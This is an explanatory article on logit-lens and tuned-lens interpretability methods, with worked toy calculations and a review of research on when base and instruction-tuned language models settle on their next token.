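# The logit lens and when instruction-tuned language models settle on their next token

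## What happens inside a language model before it outputs a token?

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens can be whole words or fragments of words, and the fixed list of tokens a model works with is its vocabulary. To write an answer, a chat assistant computes these probabilities, uses a sampling rule to pick a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Almost all such models are transformers, networks that process each token through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Users see only the text produced from the last layer's output.

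Each of the lower layers produces a list of numbers that researchers can record. The logit lens and the techniques that followed it turn each layer's numbers into a provisional next-token prediction. Researchers can then study at what depth a prediction forms, and whether the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant changes that depth.

### One token position, from embedding to softmax

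Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers, a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and a vector of 4,096 numbers at every token position, according to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model turns each token into such a vector by looking up the token's row in its embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. The row at the last position represents the token "is" and contains no information about France.

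This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions. The first comes from its attention block, the only part of the network that moves information between positions. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel (32 in Llama 3 8B). Each head compares the current position with itself and every earlier one, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of vectors it computes from those positions. Another matrix maps the heads' outputs back to 4,096 numbers, which the model adds to the stream. This is how the vector at "is" can pick up information about "France".

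The second addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which some papers call the "feed-forward block". It works on one position at a time. In Llama 3 8B, it expands the 4,096 numbers to 14,336, applies a non-linear function, and projects the result back down to 4,096. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, says roughly that attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLP blocks transform it and often supply stored facts.

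If x is the vector that enters a layer, u the vector halfway through and y the vector that leaves, then

u = x + Attention(norm(x))

y = u + MLP(norm(u))

where the attention block also has access to the vectors at earlier positions. The function "norm" is normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a workable range. Many current models use a version named RMSNorm. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives its formula as norm(x) = γ · √d · x / |x|, with d the number of entries in the vector, |x| its length, and γ a learned scale for each entry. With γ set to 1, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0.85, 1.13), and so does (30, 40). Normalisation therefore discards length and keeps direction.

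Models differ in where they apply normalisation. The original transformer normalised the stream itself after every addition. Most later models normalise only the copy that a block reads, as in the two equations above. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises each block's output just before adding it to the stream (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*). In the two later designs, the stream remains a plain running sum.

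After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. Logits can be any positive or negative number, so the softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The sampling rule uses only these probabilities, called the final distribution, to select the next token.

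A language model uses only the output at the last position to choose the next token of an answer, so any information from earlier tokens has to reach that position through attention. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains this for readers from psychology. But the model computes a next-token distribution at every position, so experimenters can feed in a finished passage and collect one prediction per token without having the model generate any text.

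### Why a middle layer can be decoded

In Llama 3 8B, the vectors that leave layer 20 and layer 32 both have 4,096 entries, so the final normalisation and the unembedding can accept either. The model ordinarily applies these two steps only to the layer-32 vector, but a researcher can apply them to the layer-20 vector with a few lines of code, which is the logit lens in its simplest form. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) describes this as treating a hidden state as if it were the last layer's output. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, stress that the method needs no external probe because it uses the model's own output head.

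The running sum gives a better reason than equal size alone to expect a meaningful result from unembedding an intermediate vector. Over 32 layers, the two equations make the final vector the sum of the embedding and 64 additions, two from each layer. Because the unembedding is a linear map, each logit can be split into a sum too. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the logit of any token as a sum of separate contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each MLP block. If the embedding contributes −0.5 to the logit for "Paris", the first 20 layers together +1.5 and the last 12 layers +2.0, the final logit is 3.0. The partial total after layer 20 is 1.0, on the same scale as the final logit.

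*Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) describes the residual stream as a path through the space of token embeddings. In this picture, each point on the path yields a distribution over tokens.

Normalisation divides by the length of the whole vector, so a contribution's effect on the logits depends on everything else in the stream, and the sum is exact only if that length is held fixed at its final value. Barez and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations on the grounds that, for a given input, it acts approximately as a fixed linear step with a rescaling. That simplification is reasonable for the decomposition, but a lens normalises the intermediate vector by that vector's own length, so its readouts are not quite partial sums of the final logits. A larger concern, which algebra can't settle, is that the middle layers may store information in directions that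 only later layers convert into something the unembedding can use.

### Describing a prediction in numbers

A readout is any distribution over the vocabulary decoded from an intermediate layer. Researchers use a few quantities to compare a readout with the final distribution, and a made-up vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show how each works. The "Paris" row continues the example above.

| Token | Logit after layer 20 | Probability after layer 20 | Final logit | Final probability |
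|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.0 | 0.245 | 3.0 | 0.844 |
| the | 2.0 | 0.665 | 1.0 | 0.114 |
| a | 0.0 | 0.090 | 0.0 | 0.042 |

The top-1 token is the one with the highest probability. After layer 20 it is "the"; at the end it is "Paris".

The logit margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. The final margin here is 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0. Because the softmax exponentiates each logit, a margin of 2.0 makes the top token e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the runner-up, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

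Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the negative sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, and its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The final distribution has an entropy of 0.52 nats and the layer-20 readout has 0.83, so the final prediction is more concentrated. An entropy of zero would mean certainty, and the maximum is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 1.10 nats for three tokens and about 11.8 for Llama 3's 128,000.

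The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · ln(p / q)

with the sum running over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With the layer-20 readout as p and the final distribution as q, "Paris" contributes −0.30, "the" +1.17 and "a" +0.07, for a total of 0.94 nats. Nearly all of the distance comes from the probability that the readout gives to "the" and the final distribution takes away again. Order matters: with p and q exchanged the result is 0.81. Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, a preprint that compares paired models layer by layer, puts the intermediate readout first, as in the calculation here.

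A prediction can match the final output by top-1 token while still differing from it by KL divergence. Suppose the readout from layer 26 gives "Paris" a probability of 0.50, "the" 0.30 and "a" 0.20. Its top-1 token is already the same as the final output's, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is still 0.34 nats. A claim that a model "decides" at a given layer therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure it is based on.

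### From base model to instruction-tuned model

Developers first train a network to predict text, and the checkpoint (the saved set of weights) at the end of that stage is the base model. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, this stage used about four trillion tokens. A base model continues documents, so if it is given "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce a second quiz question, because quiz questions on the web come in lists.

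Further training turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, which answers. The usual recipe has two or three stages.

- Supervised fine-tuning shows the model pairs of prompts and good responses. The objective is still next-token prediction; only the text changes. For Llama 3, Meta's team counted errors on the response and ignored those on the prompt.
- Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected, and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the other. The common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs directly and avoids the reinforcement-learning loop around a separate reward model that older methods needed.
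- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets the model write its own answers and rewards those that pass an automatic check. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, a deterministic rule-based verifier takes the place of a learned reward model. Mathematics problems suit this well, and so do instructions whose fulfilment a script can confirm.

Developers combine these methods differently. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with no verifiable-reward stage. The OLMo 2 recipe uses all three methods in sequence. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation from a larger instruction-tuned teacher (the small model learns to imitate the large one), followed by reinforcement learning with a mixture of rewards. The term "instruction-tuned" therefore covers models trained in different ways, and an effect that appears across several model families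 may not have the same cause in each.

Base models may also have been trained on instruction data. Walsh and colleagues list 17 billion tokens of it in the pool from which they drew the last stage of OLMo 2's base training. For the successor, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces at that stage to prepare the model for later tuning. A base model may therefore already have been trained on many instructions followed by answers, but it lacks the dedicated training that comes afterwards. Ettinger and colleagues also released the checkpoints between the stages, plus variants that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which experimenters can use to separate one stage's effect from another's.

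Instruction tuning usually changes a model's weights but not its architecture. Layer 20 of the tuned model therefore corresponds to layer 20 of the base model, with the same input and output sizes. The base and tuned Gemma 3 models also share a tokenizer. This lets researchers compare the two models layer by layer, and even move layers from one checkpoint to the other.

Instruction-tuned models differ from base models not only in their weights but also in the input they expect. They expect a chat template, a fixed format in which special tokens mark where each message begins and ends and who sent it. In Llama 3's format, header tokens give the source and destination of a message, and termination tokens signal the end of the turn. Base models often come without a template. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) reports that only the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B ships with one, and it uses a copy in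 the same style for the base version. The turn markers were already in the base model's vocabulary, so they were valid input, but the model may not have learned to use them during base training.

The template complicates comparisons between tuned and base models. If the tuned model gets its template and the base model gets plain text, they differ in input as well as in weights. Without the template, the tuned model runs in a format its developers did not prepare it for. Zhou regards the template as part of what the developers trained and released, and uses it in the main condition, with plain text as a check. This choice is defensible for studying models as people use them, but weaker for isolating the effect of the change in weights.

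### Two ways for a pair to differ

Most comparisons of base and tuned models look at outputs, such as which answers are right, which requests a model refuses, and how the prose sounds. Laubrock describes an influential view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires its knowledge in base training and later stages mainly teach it format and style. If that is correct, tuning should leave the internal representations largely unchanged and alter how the model turns them into an answer. Outputs alone cannot test this because they show only the result of the computation.

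A base model and its tuned partner can differ in what they predict and in how deep in the network the prediction becomes readable. For example, both might finish with "Paris" at a probability of 0.844, but "Paris" might lead the base model's readouts from layer 18 onward and the tuned model's only from layer 27. Zhou compared six pairs and reports that the tuned models settle later. Those pairs range from 27 layers (DeepSeek-V2-Lite) to 36 (Qwen 3 4B), so layer 20 is about three quarters of the way up one model and little more than halfway up another. Comparisons across families therefore have to use relative depth.

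Whether information is readable at a given layer depends on the decoder as much as on the model. If applying the unembedding at layer 18 does not yield "Paris", the information may be absent, or it may be present in a form that the unembedding was never trained to decode.

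## How does the logit lens work, and what did it first show?

If h_l is the residual vector that leaves layer l, the logit lens readout is

softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

where norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding, with one row per vocabulary token. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector, so it is high when the vector points in that row's direction.

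*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the formula from the full model. The full model computes its final logits by adding the later layers' updates to h_l, then normalising and unembedding the sum. The lens sets those updates to zero. Ferrando and colleagues describe the result as the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers, which it never does in ordinary use.

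The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model once on a text and store the residual vector after each layer, at each position.
2. Apply the final normalisation to every stored vector.
3. Multiply by the unembedding, and add its bias if the model has one.
4. Apply the softmax and record the top tokens, or the scores of whichever tokens matter to the experiment.

Applying the logit lens to one run of a 32-layer model on a 100-token passage yields 3,200 distributions, one per token at each layer. Most studies keep only a fraction of them. For example, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded only the logits of the answer letters at the last position. The last layer's readout has to equal the model's actual output, so comparing the two is a quick way to check the code.

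### A model small enough to calculate by hand

A toy model has three layers, two numbers in its residual stream and a vocabulary of "Paris", "the" and "a". The unembedding rows for these tokens are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 1). The normalisation is RMSNorm with γ set to 1, so every normalised vector has length √2, about 1.41. The embedding is (−3, 0), and the three layers add (0, 4), (6, 0) and (9, 1) in turn.

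| After layer | Residual vector | Normalised vector | "Paris" | "the" | "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−3, 4) | (−0.85, 1.13) | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 2 | (3, 4) | (0.85, 1.13) | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 3 | (12, 5) | (1.31, 0.54) | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The last three columns are probabilities. For layer 2, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so normalisation multiplies it by 1.41/5. The logits are then 2 × 0.85 = 1.70 for "Paris", 2 × 1.13 = 2.26 for "the" and −2 × 0.85 + 1.13 = −0.57 for "a", and the softmax turns these into the probabilities in the table. The most probable token changes from "a" to "the" to "Paris". Only the last row affects the model's output.

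### Which vector, and which normalisation

Researchers usually read the stream after a whole layer, once the attention and MLP blocks have both added to it. They can also read it between the two blocks. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, reads it just before each attention block and just before each MLP block. The vector just before attention in layer 20 is the same vector that leaves layer 19, so two papers can give the same vector layer numbers that differ by one.

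Unembedding a single block's output is a different measurement because it covers only that block's contribution and leaves out the running total. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025), a software toolkit, captures attention and MLP outputs separately for Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models. In the toy model, layer 2 adds (6, 0), which alone decodes to "Paris" with probability 0.94, while the stream after layer 2 still gives "the" the highest probability.

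Some accounts omit the normalisation. Barez and colleagues, for example, give the formula as W_U · h_l, which is fine as a sketch but would change the results if run as code. Without normalisation, the toy model's layer-2 logits are 6, 8 and −2, and the probability of "the" is 0.88 instead of 0.61. At layer 3, the probability of "Paris" is over 0.999 instead of 0.81. The vectors in this example get longer with depth, so the later readouts look more certain partly because of length, which the real output step would remove.

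Normalisation keeps the tokens in the same order here only because γ is 1. If γ were (2, 1), "Paris" would score highest with the normalised layer-2 vector, whereas "the" would still score highest with the raw vector. GPT-2 uses an older function, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned offset, and either operation can reorder tokens too. According to Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, the basic reason for normalising first is that the unembedding was trained on vectors that had already passed through the final normalisation.

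### The 2020 post

In *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist introduced and named the logit lens. The post made the technique popular, though a reader later pointed out that a paper on BERT, Google's model for filling in masked words, had used nearly the same one a few months earlier.

nostalgebraist mainly studied the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 48 layers, 1,600 numbers per position and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so unembedding a raw input vector roughly returns the input token. nostalgebraist normalised the intermediate vectors but left out LayerNorm's learned scale and offset, which differs slightly from the formula in later papers.

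The text came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. For each position and every second layer, the plots showed the top token, coloured by its logit. After "an aut", intermediate layers gave "oreceptor", and later ones changed this to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an earlier readout was "million" and the model's final output was a comma, though the right word was "billion". The readouts converged on the model's output whether or not it was correct.

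The guesses usually started as nonsense in some very early layers, then became shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, and then improved, though any of these phases could be missing. nostalgebraist also plotted the rank of the model's eventual top token at each layer, and reported that the uncertainty had usually fallen drastically by the middle of the network, even where the top candidates were still in the wrong order.

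Some predictions appeared much later. Given a text that read "when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and then began the same phrase again, GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, since the repetition is obvious in the input. In a passage that kept repeating, the lower half of the network showed no sign of the pattern even after several repetitions.

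The early layers were more puzzling because their readouts almost never looked like the input. nostalgebraist had expected them to decode to something like the input token, with a gradual change to the output in the middle layers. The KL divergence between the final distribution and the readout dropped sharply after the first layer, then fell smoothly. (These plots put the final distribution first in the KL, the reverse of Zhou's order.) nostalgebraist speculated that GPT-2 immediately converts inputs into predicted outputs and then refines them. That didn't explain how the model could still copy a word such as "plasma" later on. The input token might survive as the model's expectation of what usually follows it. nostalgebraist doubted this, partly because the earliest readouts should then look like guesses made without context. They often did, but just as often they were odd tokens such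 as "Garland".

Readers of the post questioned the size of this jump, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, as a true distance would. A readout's closeness to the output therefore does not determine how far it is from the input. In response, nostalgebraist added plots that compared every layer with the input directly. The jump was still there, but much smaller, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, well above the bottom of the 50,257-token list. The first "plasma" stayed especially prominent, perhaps because the model keeps rare tokens available for copying. However, "G" and "PT" did not stay as prominent, even though they were also new to the passage, which is evidence against that guess. Another reader found the jump unsurprising, because an embedding depends on one token while the first layer can use all the preceding text. That seems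 to explain a large first step well, but not the result for "Garland".

The post's evidence was limited to a handful of passages that one person inspected by eye in one family of models. nostalgebraist also cautioned that the vectors probably contain information that a list of tokens can't express. In a notebook added in 2021, nostalgebraist extended the work to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo and CTRL, examined the attention and MLP blocks separately, and tried a modified decoder because some of these models were hard to read.

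### Do layers refine a running guess?

The smooth convergence in GPT-2 fit an existing idea about image networks. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, calls this idea the iterative inference hypothesis and traces it to papers from 2017 and 2018. According to the hypothesis, layers connected by a running sum improve one representation step by step rather than each building a new one. In a language model, this would mean that every layer makes a small correction to a developing next-token prediction.

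Belrose and colleagues tested this in two ways on Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers. The first test starts from an approximation that Jastrzębski and colleagues had worked out for image classifiers. If F_j is what layer j adds to the stream and L is the prediction loss, then

L(h_final) ≈ L(h_l) + Σ F_j · ∂L/∂h_j

with the sum running over the layers after l. A layer lowers the loss, to a first approximation, when its addition points against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In every layer of Pythia, the cosine similarity between the addition and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time.

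The cosine similarities never exceeded 0.05 in size. Similarities of this size are far larger than chance would produce in a space of over eight million dimensions, where only 5% of random pairs fell below −0.0006. But even at a cosine of 0.05, only 0.25% of an addition's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest could serve other purposes, such as storing information for a later layer. The result therefore supports a slight, consistent push towards a better prediction, but it doesn't establish that this is most of what a layer does.

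For the other test, Belrose and colleagues deleted layers one at a time. If each layer makes only a small correction, deleting any one of them should do little harm. They found that deleting any layer except the first barely increased the error, and the exception matches the first-layer jump in GPT-2. *Is One Layer Enough?* adds the evidence of self-repair, in which later layers partly compensate when researchers disable an earlier component. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applied a chosen range of layers repeatedly to the same vector, without changing any weights, and found modest but consistent gains in accuracy. Such gains would be expected if those layers perform a general-purpose improvement, whereas tolerance of deletion alone could equally come from redundancy.

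A prediction that stays at chance for most of the network and then appears in a single layer would be evidence against the hypothesis. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal report something close to this for multiple-choice questions. In Qwen3-4B, readouts were correct on 26% of questions from the CommonsenseQA test before layer 25, about chance for four options, and on 87% after it. The model's final accuracy was 86%, so the remaining layers did not improve accuracy.

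A readout that moves towards the wrong token before it reaches the right one would also fit poorly with the idea that layers refine a prediction. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 models lists of French words with their Chinese translations and had them translate one more, such as "fleur". In the readouts, the English word "flower" rose sharply around the middle layers and then declined, and the Chinese word took over only in the last five layers. This could still be called refinement, but the middle layers would be refining a concept, and the model would choose the language only in the late layers.

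So the strong version of the hypothesis, in which every layer has a readable next-token guess that steadily improves, fails on these two tasks. The weaker version, in which most layers reduce the loss a little, fits Pythia well. The sudden jump in the multiple-choice readout is ambiguous, because the logit lens would show the same jump whether the model worked out the answer at that layer or already had it and only then moved it into directions the unembedding picks up.

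### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

The plain lens hardly works on several models. In the 2021 notebook, nostalgebraist found that it extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. A modified decoder by nostalgebraist ran the intermediate vector through the model's last layer before unembedding. This helped only partly, according to Belrose and colleagues, who show an example from GPT-Neo 2.7B in which nothing interpretable appears before layer 21.

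The logit lens fails differently on BLOOM 560M, a multilingual open model, and Meta's OPT 125M. In more than half of their layers, the top token is often the input token. This could happen if much of the input token's embedding remains in the residual stream and the model uses the same matrix to embed tokens and compute logits, as GPT-2 does. In that case, the readout would reveal little about the model's next-token prediction.

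Belrose and colleagues also measured a bias in the logit lens that is easy to miss in individual examples. They averaged each layer's readouts in GPT-Neo 2.7B over many positions and compared the result with the average of the model's final distributions. If the lens were unbiased, each token would have the same average probability in both. For most layers, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits, whereas the same measure between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits. They argue that one therefore can't treat the sequence of readouts as a belief changing with new evidence, because a rational belief should not drift in a predictable direction.

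Even where the lens works, its early readouts are unreliable. In Llama-2, Wendler and colleagues found that readouts in the first half of the layers had an entropy of about 14 bits, close to the roughly 15 bits of a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the top tokens in early layers mostly come from outside the 1,000 most frequent. This may not reveal what models do first, because that group contains tens of thousands of tokens and a decoder choosing almost at random would usually pick from it. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between scripts, restricts its lens analysis to the last ten layers for this reason.

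### Why the middle layers can be unreadable

Training compares only the final distribution with the text, so the vector after layer 12 doesn't have to produce sensible predictions when the unembedding is applied to it, provided that layers 13 onwards can use it. nostalgebraist illustrated this with a thought experiment in which a network performs exactly GPT-2's computation but rotates the vector at every layer, which would make the lens produce garbage throughout.

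In the toy model, the final vector is (12, 5), which decodes to "Paris" with probability 0.81. Rotating it by 90 degrees gives (−5, 12), which has the same length and carries the same information but decodes to "the" at 0.55, "a" at 0.44 and "Paris" at 0.01. If layer 2 output the rotated vector, layer 3 could restore the original by adding (17, −7). "Paris" would then seem to arise only in the last layer, although layer 2 had already determined it.

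nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't behave like this. A layer that adds nothing leaves the vector unchanged, so the running sum tends to keep information in the same directions unless there is a reason to move it. And weight decay, a common training penalty on the squares of the weights, favours many small changes over one large one: a single change of size 4 costs 16, while four changes of size 1 cost 4 in total. Both are reasonable, but they describe tendencies. GPT-Neo also has a running sum, and the lens still fails on it.

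Belrose and colleagues identify two more specific causes. The first is that the later layers' additions may not average out to zero, so the model can come to rely on their average as a constant, which the lens leaves out. If layer 3 of the toy model added (9, 1) to every vector, the layer-2 readouts would understate "Paris" in every context. Belrose and colleagues measured this kind of bias in GPT-Neo.

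The other cause is that the directions change with depth. Belrose and colleagues compared how the entries of the residual vectors vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B, and found that the patterns differ more between layers that are further apart. The last layer often differs abruptly from the ones before it. They also found a few entries with extremely high variance. These are unevenly spread over the layers and can distort a readout on their own.

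A model may use some information internally without ever expressing it in the output. Ferrando and colleagues describe work by Cancedda on Llama 2, in which early MLP blocks write signals into what he calls a "dark subspace", the directions to which the unembedding responds least. These signals influence where later attention heads attend, but they barely show up in the logits. Wendler and colleagues likewise conclude that Llama 2's middle layers work in a concept space partly at right angles to the directions that represent tokens. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are both meant to reduce the mismatch between intermediate vectors and the unembedding by transforming the vectors before unembedding them.

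## What do the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens change?

The tuned lens multiplies the intermediate vector by a matrix and adds an offset, both trained to match the model's output. The Jacobian lens multiplies the vector by a matrix calculated from the model's derivatives, which measure how later layers respond to small changes. The two matrices have the same size and the same place in the formula, but they can give quite different words for the same vector because they are obtained differently.

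### One trained map per layer

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct the two faults they had found in the logit lens. They add a vector b_l to make up for the later layers' average contribution, and multiply by a square matrix A_l to undo the change of directions with depth:

softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

An affine map multiplies its input by a matrix and then adds a constant. If A_l is the identity matrix and b_l is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

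In the toy model, suppose layer 3 adds (9, 1) to every vector. An offset of (9, 1) then turns the layer-2 vector (3, 4) into the final vector (12, 5), and the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.35 to 0.81. If layer 2 instead outputs the rotated vector (−5, 12), a matrix that rotates it back by 90 degrees also gives (12, 5). But an unrestricted choice of matrix and offset can also mislead. For example, a matrix of zeros with an offset of (12, 5) gives "Paris" a probability of 0.81 whatever layer 2 contains.

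Training chooses A_l and b_l to minimise the average of

KL(final distribution ‖ readout)

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, not the actual next token. A decoder trained to predict the actual next token could learn things about text that the model has not, and matching the model's output removes the incentive to do so.

Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens on part of the validation set from each model's own pretraining data where they could get it. For GPT-2 and BLOOM, they used the validation set of the Pile, a large public text collection. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or some 66 million tokens. Every map started as the identity, so training began from the logit lens and moved away from it only where that reduced the KL divergence. Training a full set of maps took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

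Reusing the model's unembedding also keeps the maps small. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B, A_l would have about 17 million entries, while a new unembedding for each layer would have over 500 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training new unembeddings needed more steps and larger batches, and often gave worse predictions.

### Perplexity and bias

Perplexity measures how well a distribution predicts the actual text, and lower is better. It is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to each correct next token, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to an even choice among ten tokens. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its results varied less between independently trained models. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the tuned lens also gave plausible tokens many layers before the logit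 lens did.

Belrose and colleagues tested the logit lens and the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M, with and without nostalgebraist's trick of running the vector through the last layer before unembedding. The tuned lens did much better either way, so the trained map helps in a way that the extra layer does not.

The tuned lens also has far less bias than the logit lens. This is unsurprising, because any decoder trained to match the final distribution will learn how often the model predicts each token overall. The offset b_l can supply much of this frequency information without using anything from the passage. Low bias makes the sequence of readouts easier to interpret, but it is weak evidence that a given readout reflects what the model has computed so far.

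Testing the maps on layers they were not trained for gives better evidence that they correct for gradual changes in direction. The maps usually performed only modestly worse on neighbouring layers. The drop in performance was larger between layers whose residual vectors vary in less similar ways, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and the size of the drop.

### Do the lens and the model depend on the same features?

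A trained decoder might rely on something in the residual stream that correlates with the output but that the later layers never use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by removing directions from the residual vector:

1. Find the direction whose removal changes the lens's readout most. Removal here means setting the component along that direction to its average over a dataset, because setting it to zero could give the model a vector unlike any it normally processes.
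2. Find the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and repeat.
3. Remove each direction from the model's own residual stream, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the final distribution moves.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens's readout and its effect on the model's final distribution was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and removing even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

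An intervention can change both a lens's readout and the model's final distribution a great deal, but in different ways. To test how similar the changes were in Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each layer, replaced their content with content from another text, and compared the resulting changes in the readout and the final distribution. The two changes were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

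These are good tests of whether the tuned lens relies on irrelevant features, at least in small models on ordinary text, but they don't show how the model uses the features. For example, a direction at layer 18 could affect the output only after two or three more steps of computation, and the tuned lens could still map that direction straight to the answer.

### Reading Vicuna with a lens trained on LLaMA

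Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned descendant requires choosing between one lens for both and a separate lens for each. Belrose and colleagues provide some evidence on this choice from Meta's LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B, an open chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. They trained a tuned lens on each model, both on text sampled from RedPajama, an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training data. They then read Vicuna using the LLaMA lens's affine maps with Vicuna's own unembedding.

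Belrose and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each layer's readout and Vicuna's final distribution. On held-out RedPajama text, the transferred lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from the final distribution than the lens trained on Vicuna. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which consists of conversations with an assistant, the two lenses did not differ significantly. The transferred lens also did substantially better than Vicuna's logit lens. They conclude that fine-tuning has a minimal effect on the representations that the tuned lens uses.

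That conclusion is a little too strong. If a token averages four bytes, 0.3 bits per byte is 1.2 bits, or about 0.83 nats, per token. This figure is for the worst layer, but it is close to the 0.94 nats that separated the readout favouring "the" from the final output favouring "Paris" in the first worked example. A difference between two models in how early they settle could easily be smaller than that.

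The conversation result is also harder to interpret than it looks, because neither lens was trained on conversations. The gap between the lenses appeared on RedPajama, which the Vicuna lens was trained on, so a Vicuna lens trained on chats might have beaten the transferred lens on chats as well. The result also comes from a single pair of models from 2023. Newer models that have gone through several rounds of preference optimisation or reinforcement learning may have moved further from their base models.

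Still, given this result, researchers can reasonably use the same lens for both models in a pair if they account for the direction of the error. A base model's lens fits the tuned model less well, which increases the distance between the tuned model's readouts and its final distribution. The tuned model can then seem to settle later even if it does not. Training a separate lens for each model avoids this bias, but a difference in how well the two lenses were trained can then be mistaken for a difference between the models. A result found with both methods would be more convincing than a result from either alone.

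### Replacing the remaining layers with their derivative

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper compares the words the lens finds to the contents of a "global workspace", a term from a neuroscientific account of how some information in the brain becomes available for report and reasoning. The lens doesn't depend on this comparison, and according to *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, it finds something significant whether or not the analogy holds.

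Let f be everything that the model computes between layer l and the final layer L, so that h_L = f(h_l). If δ is a small change to h_l, then to first order

f(h_l + δ) ≈ f(h_l) + J δ, with J = ∂h_L/∂h_l

J is the Jacobian, a square matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the j-th number at layer l. Each layer adds an update F to the vector it receives, so its own derivative is the identity matrix I plus the derivative of F. For a single position, the chain rule multiplies these together:

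J = (I + ∂F_L/∂h_{L−1}) ⋯ (I + ∂F_{l+1}/∂h_l)

Because the model is non-linear, J differs between prompts and between positions, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of how to detect hidden backdoors in models, notes. The lens uses an average, J_l = E[∂h_L/∂h_l], and the readout is

softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

If the later layers' updates did not depend on h_l, every ∂F would be zero, J_l would be the identity, and the formula would reduce to the logit lens.

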